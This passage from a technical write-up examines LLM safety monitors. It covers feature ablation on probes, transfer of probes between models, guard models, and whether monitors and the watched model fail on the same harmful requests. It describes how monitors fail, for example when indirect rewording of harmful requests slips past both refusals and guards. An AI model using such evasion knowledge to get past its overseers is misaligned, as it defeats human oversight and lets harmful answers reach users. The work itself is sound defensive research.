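Tests with other numbers of features are not comparable with the table. With 23 features per group, the shared group flipped 10.5% of answers, the probe-only group 5.9% and the random group 1.0%. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested groups of 28 on the other half, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. The shared group still had more effect than the probe-only group, but by less than four percentage points. Larger shared groups flipped up to 26.9% of answers with 54 features and 31% with 96, but only 10% with 126. The lowest-ranked features affected the margin in the opposite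 direction, so removing them cancelled part of the effect.

### Why activation strength matters

A feature can be closely aligned with the probe but contribute almost nothing to its score because it hardly fires. Suppose one feature has an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.01, and another has an alignment of 0.2 and an activation of 5. They contribute

$$0.9\times0.01 = 0.009 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2\times5 = 1.0$$

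to the score. A ranking by alignment puts the unimportant feature first.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) gives an extreme case, using small artificial networks whose true features are known. In a poorly trained sparse autoencoder, 17 of the 22 features that closely matched a true feature's direction never fired when that true feature was present, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained one. Ablating a feature that doesn't fire has no effect, because there is nothing to subtract. But pushing the activation along some of these features' directions strongly changed the network's output, so an ablation that has no effect does not show that the direction is irrelevant.

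Tiwari and colleagues took activation strength into account by learning a weight $a_i$ between 0 and 1 for every feature. They chose the weights that best reproduced the probe's score $m$ while keeping as many as possible near zero:

$$\min_a\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\sum_i a_i f_i c_i - m}{s}\right)^2\right] + \lambda\sum_i a_i,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the score and $\lambda$ was 0.01. They then ablated the 16 features with the largest weights. Only three of these were among the 16 most aligned with the probe, but the group flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole probe direction.

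The researchers chose these 16 features for their contribution to the probe's score, without using any information about the model's answers. Removing them still caused the most flips of any 16-feature group, as well as the largest change in the probe's score. Tiwari and colleagues write that the change in the probe's score runs opposite to the change in behaviour, but that holds only when comparing the shared features with the most aligned ones. The features that produced the probe's score were a good guide to the features behind the model's answers, although weights alone were a poor one.

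The 12% overlap has the same weakness, since neither ranking includes activation strength. That may also explain why the features with the largest gradients had so little effect. For a small contribution, removing feature $i$ changes the margin by about $-f_i\,\partial M/\partial f_i$, so removing an inactive feature has no effect, however large its gradient. A fairer comparison would rank features by $f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$ for the probe and by $f_i\,\partial M/\partial f_i$ for the model. The overlap between those lists could be much higher or lower than 12%.

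### How far the result reaches

Removing the probe's direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction was causal. The experiment shows that a direction the model uses can be a mixture in which some features with large weights have little effect on the answer. If a monitor relies on features the model can do without, training that rewards low monitor scores may erase the monitor's signal without changing what the model does.

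The random control is weaker than it looks because removing 16 random features usually leaves the activation unchanged. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports about 91 active features per token for an autoencoder of this width at the same layer of Gemma. At that rate, 16 random features include an average of only 0.09 active ones. The 0.8% flip rate confirms that the procedure itself does little damage, but other features of similar strength might still flip just as many answers. The comparison with the most aligned features is better evidence because removing those took away more of the activation and still had less effect.

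In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so the flip rates differed much less than these counts suggest, at 12.1% for "True" answers and 4.4% for "False" ones. Removing the features did not make the model more honest, since its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The ablation in effect weakened the model's strong tendency to answer "True", which is a narrower result than finding the features behind its deception.

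Counting flips also misses changes in confident answers, because their margins start far from zero. This may be why the flip rate varied from 24.3% for statements about Spanish translations to zero for two of the twelve sets.

The autoencoder limits what the test can find, because any part of the probe's score that comes from reconstruction error can't be attributed to a feature. In the main experiment, the reconstructed activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals. The method failed when Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a probe that detects cheating in code written by Qwen3-8B. Reconstruction preserved only 26% of that probe's margin. Ablating 50 selected features changed 32.7% of the probe's verdicts on the reconstructed activations but only 2.1% on the real ones, so testing only the reconstructions would have greatly overestimated how much the probe depended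 on those features.

The main results come from one model, one layer, one autoencoder and a probe for truth. We don't yet know how much a harm monitor's features overlap with those behind refusal, but the same procedure could measure it.

### Adapting the test to a harm probe

For a harm probe, the natural behaviour to measure is whether the model refuses. To rank features by gradient, an engineer needs a quantity that varies smoothly, such as

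$$M_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \log\sum_{t\in R}p(t\mid x) - \log\sum_{t\in C}p(t\mid x),$$

where $R$ is a set of tokens that usually open the model's refusals and $C$ a set that usually opens its helpful answers. This margin should serve only to select features, since the first word is as narrow a measure of behaviour here as it was for attribution graphs. The test itself needs complete answers.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied how models decline questions they can't answer, and found a large gap of this kind. In Qwen3-1.7B, one autoencoder feature promotes the word "As", which opens refusals such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei pushed the model along this feature's direction on 30 questions it had answered wrongly. The most likely first token became a refusal opening in all 30 cases, but only about a third of the complete answers were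 refusals. Another feature, associated with apologies, fired on 97% of the model's natural refusals, yet pushing along it never produced an apology. A probe would find that feature useful for detecting refusals, even though it doesn't control the model's first word. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) draws a similar distinction between features that mainly respond to the input and features that mainly affect the output.

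Counting refusal phrases in complete answers can mislead too. Khindkar and Povarova studied the same Gemma model and layer as Tiwari and colleagues. When they removed the 250 features whose activations rose most on harmful requests compared with ordinary questions, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 55%. Removing 250 random features had no effect. They then removed features associated with questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt. Refusals of those questions fell from 100% to 35% by a count of refusal phrases, but a second model judging the answers found almost no increase in compliance, because Gemma had mostly replaced formal refusals with evasive replies. An engineer should therefore also measure how much harmful help each answer contains.

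Zhao and colleagues' work on separate harmfulness and refusal directions suggests that a feature read by a harm probe may affect the model's judgement of a request without affecting whether it refuses. Asking the model whether the request could cause harm, with and without the feature, would test this. If removing the feature changes the answer, the model uses that feature even if the refusal rate stays the same.

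The requests should include harmful ones that the model refuses, harmful ones that it answers, and harmless ones. If the model refuses every test request, an ablation can only reduce refusals, just as most of Gemma's flips could only go from "True" to "False" because it answered "True" so often. Results should also be reported separately for each category of harm, because an overall average could hide refusal features that belong to only one category. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses autoencoders to look for such features and for ones that several categories share.

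Before ranking features, the engineer should check how much of the probe's ability to separate harmful from harmless requests survives in the autoencoder's reconstruction. If most of it is lost, as with the code probe, the test can't identify the monitor's features. If enough survives, the engineer ranks features by their contributions to the score and to the refusal margin, using requests that won't appear in the test. If the probe averages over the whole message, the ablation has to cover every token. The engineer should measure the effect on the probe's score from the original activations, with the text held fixed.

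Besides the shared and probe-only groups, the comparison needs a model-only group of features that contribute strongly to the refusal margin but not to the probe's score. The random groups should contain features that are active on the same requests, so that ablating them causes about as much disturbance as ablating the other groups. Ablating the whole probe direction gives a reference for the size of the effects. The check for valid output now has to cover complete answers.

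The number of requests also matters. Khindkar and Povarova tested only 10 to 20 per category. With 20 requests, an observed refusal rate of 55% is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%. An engineer would need about 350 separate requests for each group of features to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a flip rate of 12% from one of 6% at the usual 5% significance level.

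## Comparing a separate guard with the model it watches

An engineer can rank a probe's features against the model's because both use the same activations. A separate guard computes its own activations in its own layers, so it and the model have no common list of features to rank. The difficulty of the comparison depends on how much of the watched model the developer reused to build the monitor.

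### What the monitor and the model share by construction

A probe works directly from the watched model's activations. Some monitors instead keep the model's early layers and retrain the last ones. Cunningham and colleagues tested this design on the largest model they had in the Claude 3 Sonnet family, in their study of representation re-use, which preceded Constitutional Classifiers++. They appended an instruction to each prompt, asking whether it contained harmful biological information, and retrained only the last layer to complete the answer with "harmful" or "not".

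The training data was about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 successful attacks by people paid to jailbreak other Claude models. Averaged over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, the retrained layer detected harmful prompts slightly better than a separate classifier that adds about 25% to the watched model's compute. The retrained layer adds 4.25%, by the researchers' illustrative figures. A probe at the end of the same appended instruction adds 3%, so most of the retrained layer's added compute comes from processing the instruction. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve on retraining one.

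The earlier layers therefore seem to contain most of the information that such a classifier can use. They may also help it with unfamiliar prompts. The partly retrained monitors did worse than some separate classifiers on data like their training data, but matched them on the test prompts.

Sharing layers could also make the monitor and the model fail together, but the tests could not show whether this happens. The attackers worked against Claude 3.5 models without access to any of these monitors, so they did not optimise their prompts against the shared layers. Cunningham and colleagues say red-teamers need to attack such a monitor directly before anyone relies on it.

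An engineer can still compare features directly for a monitor of this kind. The appended instruction comes after the user's message, so it can't change the activations in that message. At any shared layer, the engineer can calculate how sensitive both the monitor's margin and the refusal margin are to each feature of the same activation.

How much a separate guard shares with the model it watches depends on the guard's base model. Several current guards come from the same families as the models they are likely to watch. Alibaba's AI group, Qwen, fine-tuned Qwen3Guard from its Qwen3 models, and Qwen's model card lists versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Meta built Llama Guard 3-1B and Llama Guard 4 from its Llama models. To make Llama Guard 4, Meta pruned the routed experts from Llama 4 Scout, according to NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025). Routed experts are alternative MLPs,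 and a model uses only a few of them for each token. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* states that the guard has the same tokenizer and vision encoder as Scout.

A guard and the model it watches can belong to the same family without sharing an activation space. The largest Qwen3Guard presumably started with the weights of Qwen3-8B, so a probe trained on one may work unchanged on the other. The smallest Qwen3Guard has activations with fewer dimensions, so a probe trained on Qwen3-8B would not fit it. A guard from an unrelated family shares no weights with the watched model.

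### Comparing activations without matching coordinates

Two models can use different coordinates even when their activations have the same width, so a probe trained on one may fail on the other for the same reason it can fail after an update. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and activations 4,096 numbers wide. Each model's probes for unsafe answers, applied directly to the other model, had an average AUROC of 0.497, which is about chance.

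Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the problem by comparing how each model arranges the same texts relative to one another. The engineer runs $n$ texts through both models, stores the activations in matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per text, and subtracts each column's mean. The linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

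where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA lies between 0 and 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either model's activations leaves it unchanged.

CKA's weakness is that coordinates with a large variance dominate it. Suppose each model has two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. In both models, the large coordinate measures topic. The small one measures harm in the watched model and sentence length in the guard. The topic coordinates alone give a CKA of 81/82, or 0.99, although the guard's activations contain no information about harm. If both small coordinates instead measure harm and the large ones are uncorrelated between the models, CKA falls to 1/82, or 0.01, although a harm probe could transfer perfectly.

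CKA is also misleadingly high when there are few texts. For two sets of random activations of width $p$ on $n$ texts, it is about $p/(p+n)$, which is 0.89 for 500 texts and a width of 4,096. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which reduces the effect. Shuffling the rows of $Y$ and recalculating CKA gives a baseline.

Bakker and Louizos found that linear CKA did not reliably predict whether a probe would work on another model. They also hid the identities of 600 texts and tried to match them between models using only the distances among the texts. On ToxicChat, this recovered 46.8% of the matches within model families and 5.3% across families, compared with 0.16% for random guesses, so models from the same family arranged the texts much more similarly. But when the true matches were supplied, probes transferred across families did slightly better than probes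 transferred within them, with AUROCs of 0.846 and 0.823. On BeaverTails, a curated set of prompts for safety research, probes transferred within families did better, with an AUROC of 0.875 compared with 0.784 across families. These averages cover only two pairs of models of each kind, but they are a good reason to measure a transferred probe's accuracy instead of inferring it from a similarity score.

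### Carrying probes and steering directions with a linear map

To carry a probe, an engineer needs a translation between the two activation spaces. Sadeghi and Becker fitted one for every pairing of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models from their steering experiments. They ran 12,800 neutral texts, made from Wikipedia sentences, through both models and used regularised regression to predict the activations of model B from those of model A:

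$$h_B \approx M_{A\to B}\,h_A + b_{A\to B}.$$

They fitted the reverse map, $M_{B\to A}$, separately. The regression used no labels for truth or sentiment, so a direction from one model could work in the other only if both models encoded the concept along directions that the map matched to each other.

A steering direction and a probe need different maps. Steering adds a displacement $\delta$ to an activation, and the forward map turns it into the displacement $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$ in model B. A probe assigns a score to an activation. To use A's probe on B, we first have to translate B's activation back into A's coordinates:

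$$w_A\cdot h_A \approx w_A\cdot(M_{B\to A}\,h_B + b_{B\to A}) = (M_{B\to A}^{\top}w_A)\cdot h_B + \text{constant}.$$

The carried probe is therefore $M_{B\to A}^{\top}w_A$. Suppose B has the same harm and jargon features as the earlier two-feature example, but its harm feature is twice as large. The harmless question about locks, at (1.5, 1.5) in A, is then at (3, 1.5) in B. The best detector in A has weights (1, −0.9) and scores the question 0.15. The transposed reverse map halves the first weight, and the resulting weights (0.5, −0.9) give the same score in B, 1.5 − 1.35 = 0.15. The forward map would double the first weight instead, and (2, −0.9) would give a score of 4.65 and a false alarm. Doubling is correct for a push, because a displacement of 1 along the harm feature in A corresponds to 2 in B. The transposed reverse map and the forward map give the same direction only if the forward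 map is a rotation, possibly combined with a uniform scaling.

Moving a good probe to another model with the wrong map can ruin it. When Sadeghi and Becker moved probes into Gemma with the forward map, the probes' above-chance AUROC was between −10% and 17% of that of Gemma's own probe. With the correct map, it was 86% to 91%.

Six ordered pairs of models and two concepts gave 12 cases. Across these, carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Carried mean-difference directions had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own direction, and this percentage was lower than the probe's in 11 cases. The researchers had decided in advance to call 80% or more strong sharing and less than 50% weak sharing. By those criteria, nine cases were inconclusive, two showed strong sharing of both the probe and the steering direction, and one showed strong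 sharing of the probe but weak sharing of the direction.

The gap is also partly due to the AUROC scale. AUROC can't exceed 1, so a good probe can lose much of its separation between the classes ($d'$) while its AUROC falls only a little. A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 that loses a third of its $d'$ still has an AUROC of about 0.895, or 84% of its original above-chance performance. Measured by $d'$, the carried probes kept 65% to 79% of their separation, and steering carried over less well than the probes in 9 of 12 cases. The 12 cases are not independent, since they all come from three models.

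The maps may explain part of the steering loss. They accounted for 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on texts about truth or sentiment. This would probably be a bigger problem for a harm monitor, because Wikipedia sentences hardly vary in whether they request something dangerous. Adding unlabelled user requests to the neutral texts might help.

Two of the sentiment results also show why a direction's effect matters more than its angle. When the researchers carried the mean differences of Llama and Qwen into Gemma, the resulting directions were nearly perpendicular to Gemma's own mean difference, with cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02, but had 72% and 70% of its steering effect. An engineer comparing only the angles would have concluded that the models had nothing in common.

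### Carrying probes with shared anchor texts

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. They choose a set of anchor texts $a_1,\dots,a_k$, run them through every model, and describe each new text by the angles between its activation and the anchors':

$$r(x) = \big[\angle(h(x),h(a_1)),\dots,\angle(h(x),h(a_k))\big], \qquad \angle(u,v)=\arccos\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Suppose that in the watched model, the burglar's request is 20° from an anchor about breaking into cars and 70° from one about recipes. If the guard's activations are a rotated copy of the watched model's, the angles are the same in both models, and a probe that subtracts the first angle from the second gives 50° in each. Every model has one angle per anchor, so the same probe can take input from models whose activations differ in width.

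Bakker and Louizos joined the activations from all layers into one vector before calculating the angles, so that they would not have to choose matching layers. They did not rescale the layers, so the layers with the largest activations influence the result most.

Their safety test used six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 prompts each from BeaverTails and ToxicChat. Every model wrote its own answers, and Llama Guard 3-8B labelled them safe or unsafe. The researchers trained probes to predict these labels from one model's activations as it answered, then applied the probes unchanged to the other models. The 600 training prompts served as anchors. Each new model had to process the anchors once, but its answers didn't need labels.

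The table gives AUROC and recall at a 10% false positive rate, averaged over the target models. For the last row, the researchers tested each candidate probe on the other models they had labels for, then applied the best probe to the target.

| Probe | BeaverTails: AUROC, recall | ToxicChat: AUROC, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, trained on the target model | 0.965, 86.0% | 0.886, 68.6% |
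| Anchored probe, trained on the target model | 0.949, 82.0% | 0.875, 65.9% |
| Anchored probe from another model, average | 0.811, 55.4% | 0.816, 47.7% |
| Anchored probe from the selected model | 0.864, 63.5% | 0.836, 53.0% |

Describing activations by angles reduced accuracy only slightly within a model. Moving the probe to another model reduced it more, with the largest drop in recall. The selected probe kept 81% of the above-chance AUROC on BeaverTails and 90% on ToxicChat, but it missed more than a third of unsafe BeaverTails answers even when it flagged 10% of safe ones. A developer could use it as a temporary filter for a new model, but it would be a poor replacement for a probe trained on that model.

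Results on three models from other families varied more. On ToxicChat, the carried probe had an AUROC of 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B (compared with 0.896 for a probe trained on that model), 0.726 on Gemma-3-12B (compared with 0.869) and 0.669 on GPT-OSS-20B (compared with 0.731). The BeaverTails results were lower for Gemma and GPT-OSS, but they are hard to interpret because the three models gave unsafe answers to only 1.0% to 4.8% of prompts, or about 2 to 10 answers in a test set of 200 prompts.

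### What a carried probe shows about the guard's verdict

Llama Guard supplied only the labels in this experiment. Bakker and Louizos found that the watched models encode information about Llama Guard's verdicts in ways that partly correspond. They did not compare Llama Guard's activations with those of the watched models, so their results don't show how Llama Guard encodes that information.

To find out, an engineer could treat the guard as one more target. The engineer would run the guard on the same conversations and anchors, then test a probe from the watched model on the guard's activations. A guard's input normally includes its own instructions and safety policy along with each conversation. These could shift all the angles, so the guard would be worth testing both with and without them.

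If the carried probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on the guard, that is good evidence that both models encode the probe's information in corresponding ways, but the information might be trivial. Nearly every language model encodes which words occur in a text, so a probe that depends on alarming vocabulary should carry over well. A bag-of-words classifier is a useful comparison because it uses only the text, so its score doesn't depend on either model. If it also reaches 0.90, the carried probe's score is no evidence of a deeper similarity.

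Even if the information is not trivial, the guard's verdict may not depend on it, just as the model in the lock example ignored whether anyone was at home. This is especially likely if the developer fine-tuned the guard from the watched model, because the guard then inherits features for French, cooking and thousands of other things unrelated to safety. Successful transfer between two such models is therefore expected, and is only weak evidence about what the verdict depends on.

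To test whether the verdict depends on the information, the engineer has to intervene inside the guard. The engineer could sort texts by the carried probe's score, take the difference between the guard's average activations for high- and low-scoring texts, and project that direction out of the guard's activations as it processes new harmful requests. If the unsafe margin falls much more than it does after removing random directions of similar strength, the verdict depends on that direction. The direction may include other properties that vary with the probe's score, so the engineer would still need matched requests to identify which property matters.

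The engineer could also start from the difference between the guard's output weights for "unsafe" and "safe". The verdict certainly depends on this direction, because the guard's unsafe margin is the projection of its normalised final activation onto it. The engineer could use a map fitted to the normalised activations to carry this direction into the watched model as a probe. If the probe separates harmful from harmless requests there, the watched model encodes something close to what the guard's verdict measures. Showing that the watched model also acts on it would require a further ablation in that model.

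A failed transfer is weaker evidence than a successful one. On BeaverTails, Bakker and Louizos's probe from Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.829 on Mistral-7B, but the probe from Mistral had only 0.429 on Llama. Because transfer worked in one direction, its failure in the other does not show that the two models encode harm differently. In a separate test, transferred probes that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem fell to 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on GPT-OSS reached about 0.785, so the information was present but the transferred probe's weights were wrong for it. An engineer should therefore train a new probe on a guard's own activations before concluding that the guard lacks some information.

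## Whether the monitor and the model fail on the same requests

Shared features matter to a company mainly because they can cause the monitor and the model to fail on the same requests. A harmful request that the monitor misses does damage only if the model answers it, and the monitor's overall recall does not measure how often both happen.

### Recall on answered and refused requests

To measure the problem, an engineer sends harmful requests to the model without the monitor and sorts them by whether the model answered. The monitor then has a separate recall for each group:

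$$R_{\text{answered}} = \frac{\text{answered requests it flags}}{\text{answered requests}}, \qquad R_{\text{refused}} = \frac{\text{refused requests it flags}}{\text{refused requests}}.$$

Ordinary recall is the average of the monitor's recall on harmful requests the model refuses and its recall on those the model answers, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and answers 100. Monitor A flags 95% of the refused requests and 20% of the answered ones, so its ordinary recall is 87.5%, but 80 harmful answers reach users. Monitor B flags 70% of both groups, so its ordinary recall is only 70%, but 30 harmful answers reach users.

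Sorting the requests requires running each one more than once, because the model can refuse one time and comply the next. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, found 82 prompts to which a small Qwen model gave both safe and harmful responses. A monitor that scores only the prompt gives every response to that prompt the same score, so it can't tell which responses are harmful.

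### Checking whether misses overlap

If one monitor misses 40% of harmful requests, another misses 50%, and their misses are independent, both should miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. If they actually both miss 35%, something is making them fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two monitors that score the same inputs:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

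where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. Here 0.35 = 0.20 + 0.245$\rho$, so $\rho$ is about 0.61. The highest possible value is 0.82, because the two can't both miss more than the 40% that the better monitor misses. Adding the second monitor lowers the miss rate from 40% to 35%, whereas an independent one would have lowered it to 20%. Software engineers have made the same mistaken assumption. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) credits Knight and Leveson with measuring how independence fails in multi-version programming, where separate teams write the same program in the hope of making different mistakes.

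Two monitors can miss the same requests because some requests are harder to recognise as harmful, even if the monitors share no feature. Suppose half of the requests are hard in this way. The first monitor misses 80% of the hard requests and none of the easy ones, and the second misses 87.5% of the hard ones and 12.5% of the easy ones. Their overall miss rates are 40% and 50%, so if their misses were independent across all requests, both would miss 20%. But if their misses are independent only within each half, both miss 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.875 = 35%. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a strong effect of this kind. Among pairs of safeguards that did not include a guard, adjusting for how readily an unprotected model produced each harmful behaviour removed 71% of the association.

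An engineer can use the same calculation for a monitor and the model, counting an answer to a harmful request as the model's miss. If the overlap between their misses is large, the next step is to find out what the requests missed by both have in common.

### The same request in softer words

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested one candidate, explicitness, or how directly a request states its aim. A language model rewrote 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks into indirect, direct and blunt versions, and two models checked that all versions of a request asked for the same thing. Two people also checked 100 of these sets. They judged that the request stayed the same in 97% and 100% of the sets, and they picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They often disagreed with the intended order of the direct and blunt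 versions, so the comparison between indirect wording and the other two is the most reliable.

The monitored model was Gemma-4-31B-IT. Karne sampled eight responses to each version of a request and counted it as answered if at least one response complied. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. The flipped requests are the 344 that Gemma refused on every attempt when the wording was blunt but answered in a softer version. Because a softer request may deserve a milder response, Karne graded the answers against the original requests. For 297 of the 344, two automatic graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful.

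Karne tested four guards, two probes on Gemma's activations, and a reimplementation of Latent Guard. Each monitor's threshold was the score that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The table gives recall on the indirect requests and the number of flipped requests that each monitor missed.

| Monitor | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Ratio | Flipped requests missed, out of 344 |
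|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |

Every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones. The gap was smallest for gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. Its ratio was 1.1, with a confidence interval of 1.0 to 1.3, so there may be no real gap at this level, but its ratio on the direct requests was 2.0. Also, 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed between runs.

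By ratio, Llama Guard 3 looks the most dependent on what the model refuses, partly because it catches so few requests of either kind. The difference between the shares of refused and answered requests caught is 22 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and 42 to 49 for the three probes that use Gemma's activations. The probes caught more of the refused requests than any guard did, and fewer of the answered ones than any guard except Llama Guard 3, as would be expected if they rely on information that also leads Gemma to refuse. This difference is not visible in their AUROCs on the indirect requests, which were 0.83 to 0.92.

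The gap between answered and refused requests in the table could reflect severity instead of wording, because Gemma might answer the milder requests and the monitors might flag the more serious ones. Karne checked this by dividing the requests into eight categories of harm. Averaged over the four guards, recall was higher on refused requests in every category, with ratios from 1.13 to 1.88. Severity can still vary within a category, so the stronger evidence is that the guards' flag rates changed when only the wording did. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the requests in their indirect versions and 94% in their blunt versions, while Qwen3Guard flagged 40% and 99%.

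The number of misses also depends heavily on the threshold. Raising the share of harmless prompts the monitors could flag from 1% to 10% cut WildGuard's misses on flipped requests from 177 to 39, and the attention probe's from 259 to 93. Karne concludes that a looser threshold doesn't close the gap, and every ratio did stay above 1, but far fewer harmful answers would get through. Setting the 1% threshold on a different collection of harmless conversations raised the attention probe's misses to 328. Karne also repeated the guard tests with Qwen3-32B as the watched model. It answered 482 of the indirect requests, and the guards' ratios ranged from 1.0 to 3.4.

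### Whether a second monitor catches the misses

Karne also tested all 21 pairs of monitors. A pair that flags a request when either monitor does misses fewer harmful requests but produces more false positives. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 flipped requests with a false-positive rate of 1.8%. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. With stricter thresholds that kept the pair's false-positive rate at 1%, the pair missed 163, more than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone.

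Karne attributes this to the monitors missing the same kind of requests. At the stricter thresholds, 15 of the 21 pairs did share more misses than they would have if their misses were independent, but never by more than 23 of the 344 requests. The overlap is clearer at each monitor's own 1% threshold. WildGuard missed 177 requests and Qwen3Guard missed 245, so by chance they would have shared about 177 × 245/344 = 126 misses. They shared 166, a correlation of about 0.5. gpt-oss-safeguard and the attention probe shared 116 misses, compared with an expected 115.

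Some pairs of monitors overlap a good deal in which of these requests they miss, and others hardly at all. Yet pairing gpt-oss-safeguard with the attention probe gained nothing, because the pair had a 1.7% false positive rate and missed about as many requests as gpt-oss-safeguard alone did at a similar false positive rate. Independent misses are useful only if the second monitor catches enough to justify its false alarms. The flipped requests are also all hard ones, like the hard half in the earlier example, so two monitors can be nearly independent on them and still miss the same requests across ordinary harmful traffic.

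### Harm readings in the model and the guard

Karne measured how far activations extended along a harmfulness direction to see why softer wording affects both systems. In Gemma, this direction was the mean difference at the last token of the instruction, as in Zhao and colleagues' work. Karne expressed each reading in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1, and those it answered averaged 1.2. Latent Guard's threshold was 2.1, between these averages, so it flagged most of the refused requests and missed most of the answered ones. Readings for the flipped requests fell by 3.8 standard deviations from the blunt versions to the softer versions that Gemma answered.

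In Qwen3Guard, the reading for the flipped requests also fell, by 2.1 of its own standard deviations, and Llama Guard 3 showed a similar trend. But this direction explains only part of Qwen3Guard's verdict. Used alone with a 1% threshold, it caught 13% of the answered indirect requests, while the guard caught 26%.

Karne then used steering to test whether Qwen3Guard's verdict depends on explicitness. Karne used half of the requests to calculate the explicitness direction, which is the average change in activation from the indirect to the blunt version. Karne added this direction at eight layers while the guard processed indirect requests from the other half, all of which Gemma had answered. A strength of 1 is the average distance between the two versions. The table shows the share of requests that the guard flagged.

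| Strength | Explicitness direction | With its harm component removed | Explicitness direction from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

At half strength, the explicitness direction raised the flag rate from 26% to 91%, while a random direction of the same length raised it only to 28%. With the harm component projected out, the rate still rose to 57%, although the harm reading barely changed. A direction computed from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests raised it to 70%, so the effect does not require a direction learned from harmful text.

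This is good evidence that explicitness can change the guard's verdict. The evidence that explicitness works separately from harm is weaker because, as Karne acknowledges, removing one mean-difference direction can leave harm information along others. The random control is also a weak comparison, since a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to everything the guard uses. A shift between two unrelated styles, such as formal and casual writing, would be a stricter control. Karne steered only harmful requests, so the experiment can't show whether the same steering would make the guard flag harmless ones. Bluntness alone evidently doesn't trigger the guard, since it flagged only 1.4% of ordinary harmless prompts in their original wording.

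Gemma's harm reading falls when it starts to answer, but Karne did not intervene in Gemma, so the evidence for the watched model is only correlational. An engineer could test for a shared cause by patching the harmfulness component from each blunt request into the run on its indirect version. If Gemma then refused and the probe's score rose above its threshold, both would be missing requests for the same reason. If only the probe's score rose, softer wording would be affecting Gemma and the probe through different features.

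### Retraining the guard on several wordings

An indirect request might contain too little evidence of harm for any monitor to flag it without also flagging innocent people who write indirectly. Karne tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and measuring its recall on the other 197. Gemma had answered the indirect versions of 105 of those 197. Karne set a new threshold for each version of the guard at 1% false positives.

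| Added training data | Recall on answered requests | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged | Average recall on 24 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in all three versions | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three versions | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
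| As above, with extra harmless examples and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

All the fine-tuned guards also trained on harmless text. When only the harmful requests came in several versions, the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm and flagged 16.1% of harmless indirect requests. Adding harmless requests in all three versions reduced this to 1.1% and kept recall at 89%. The harmful indirect requests therefore contained enough evidence to distinguish them from ordinary harmless ones, but the original guard was not using it.

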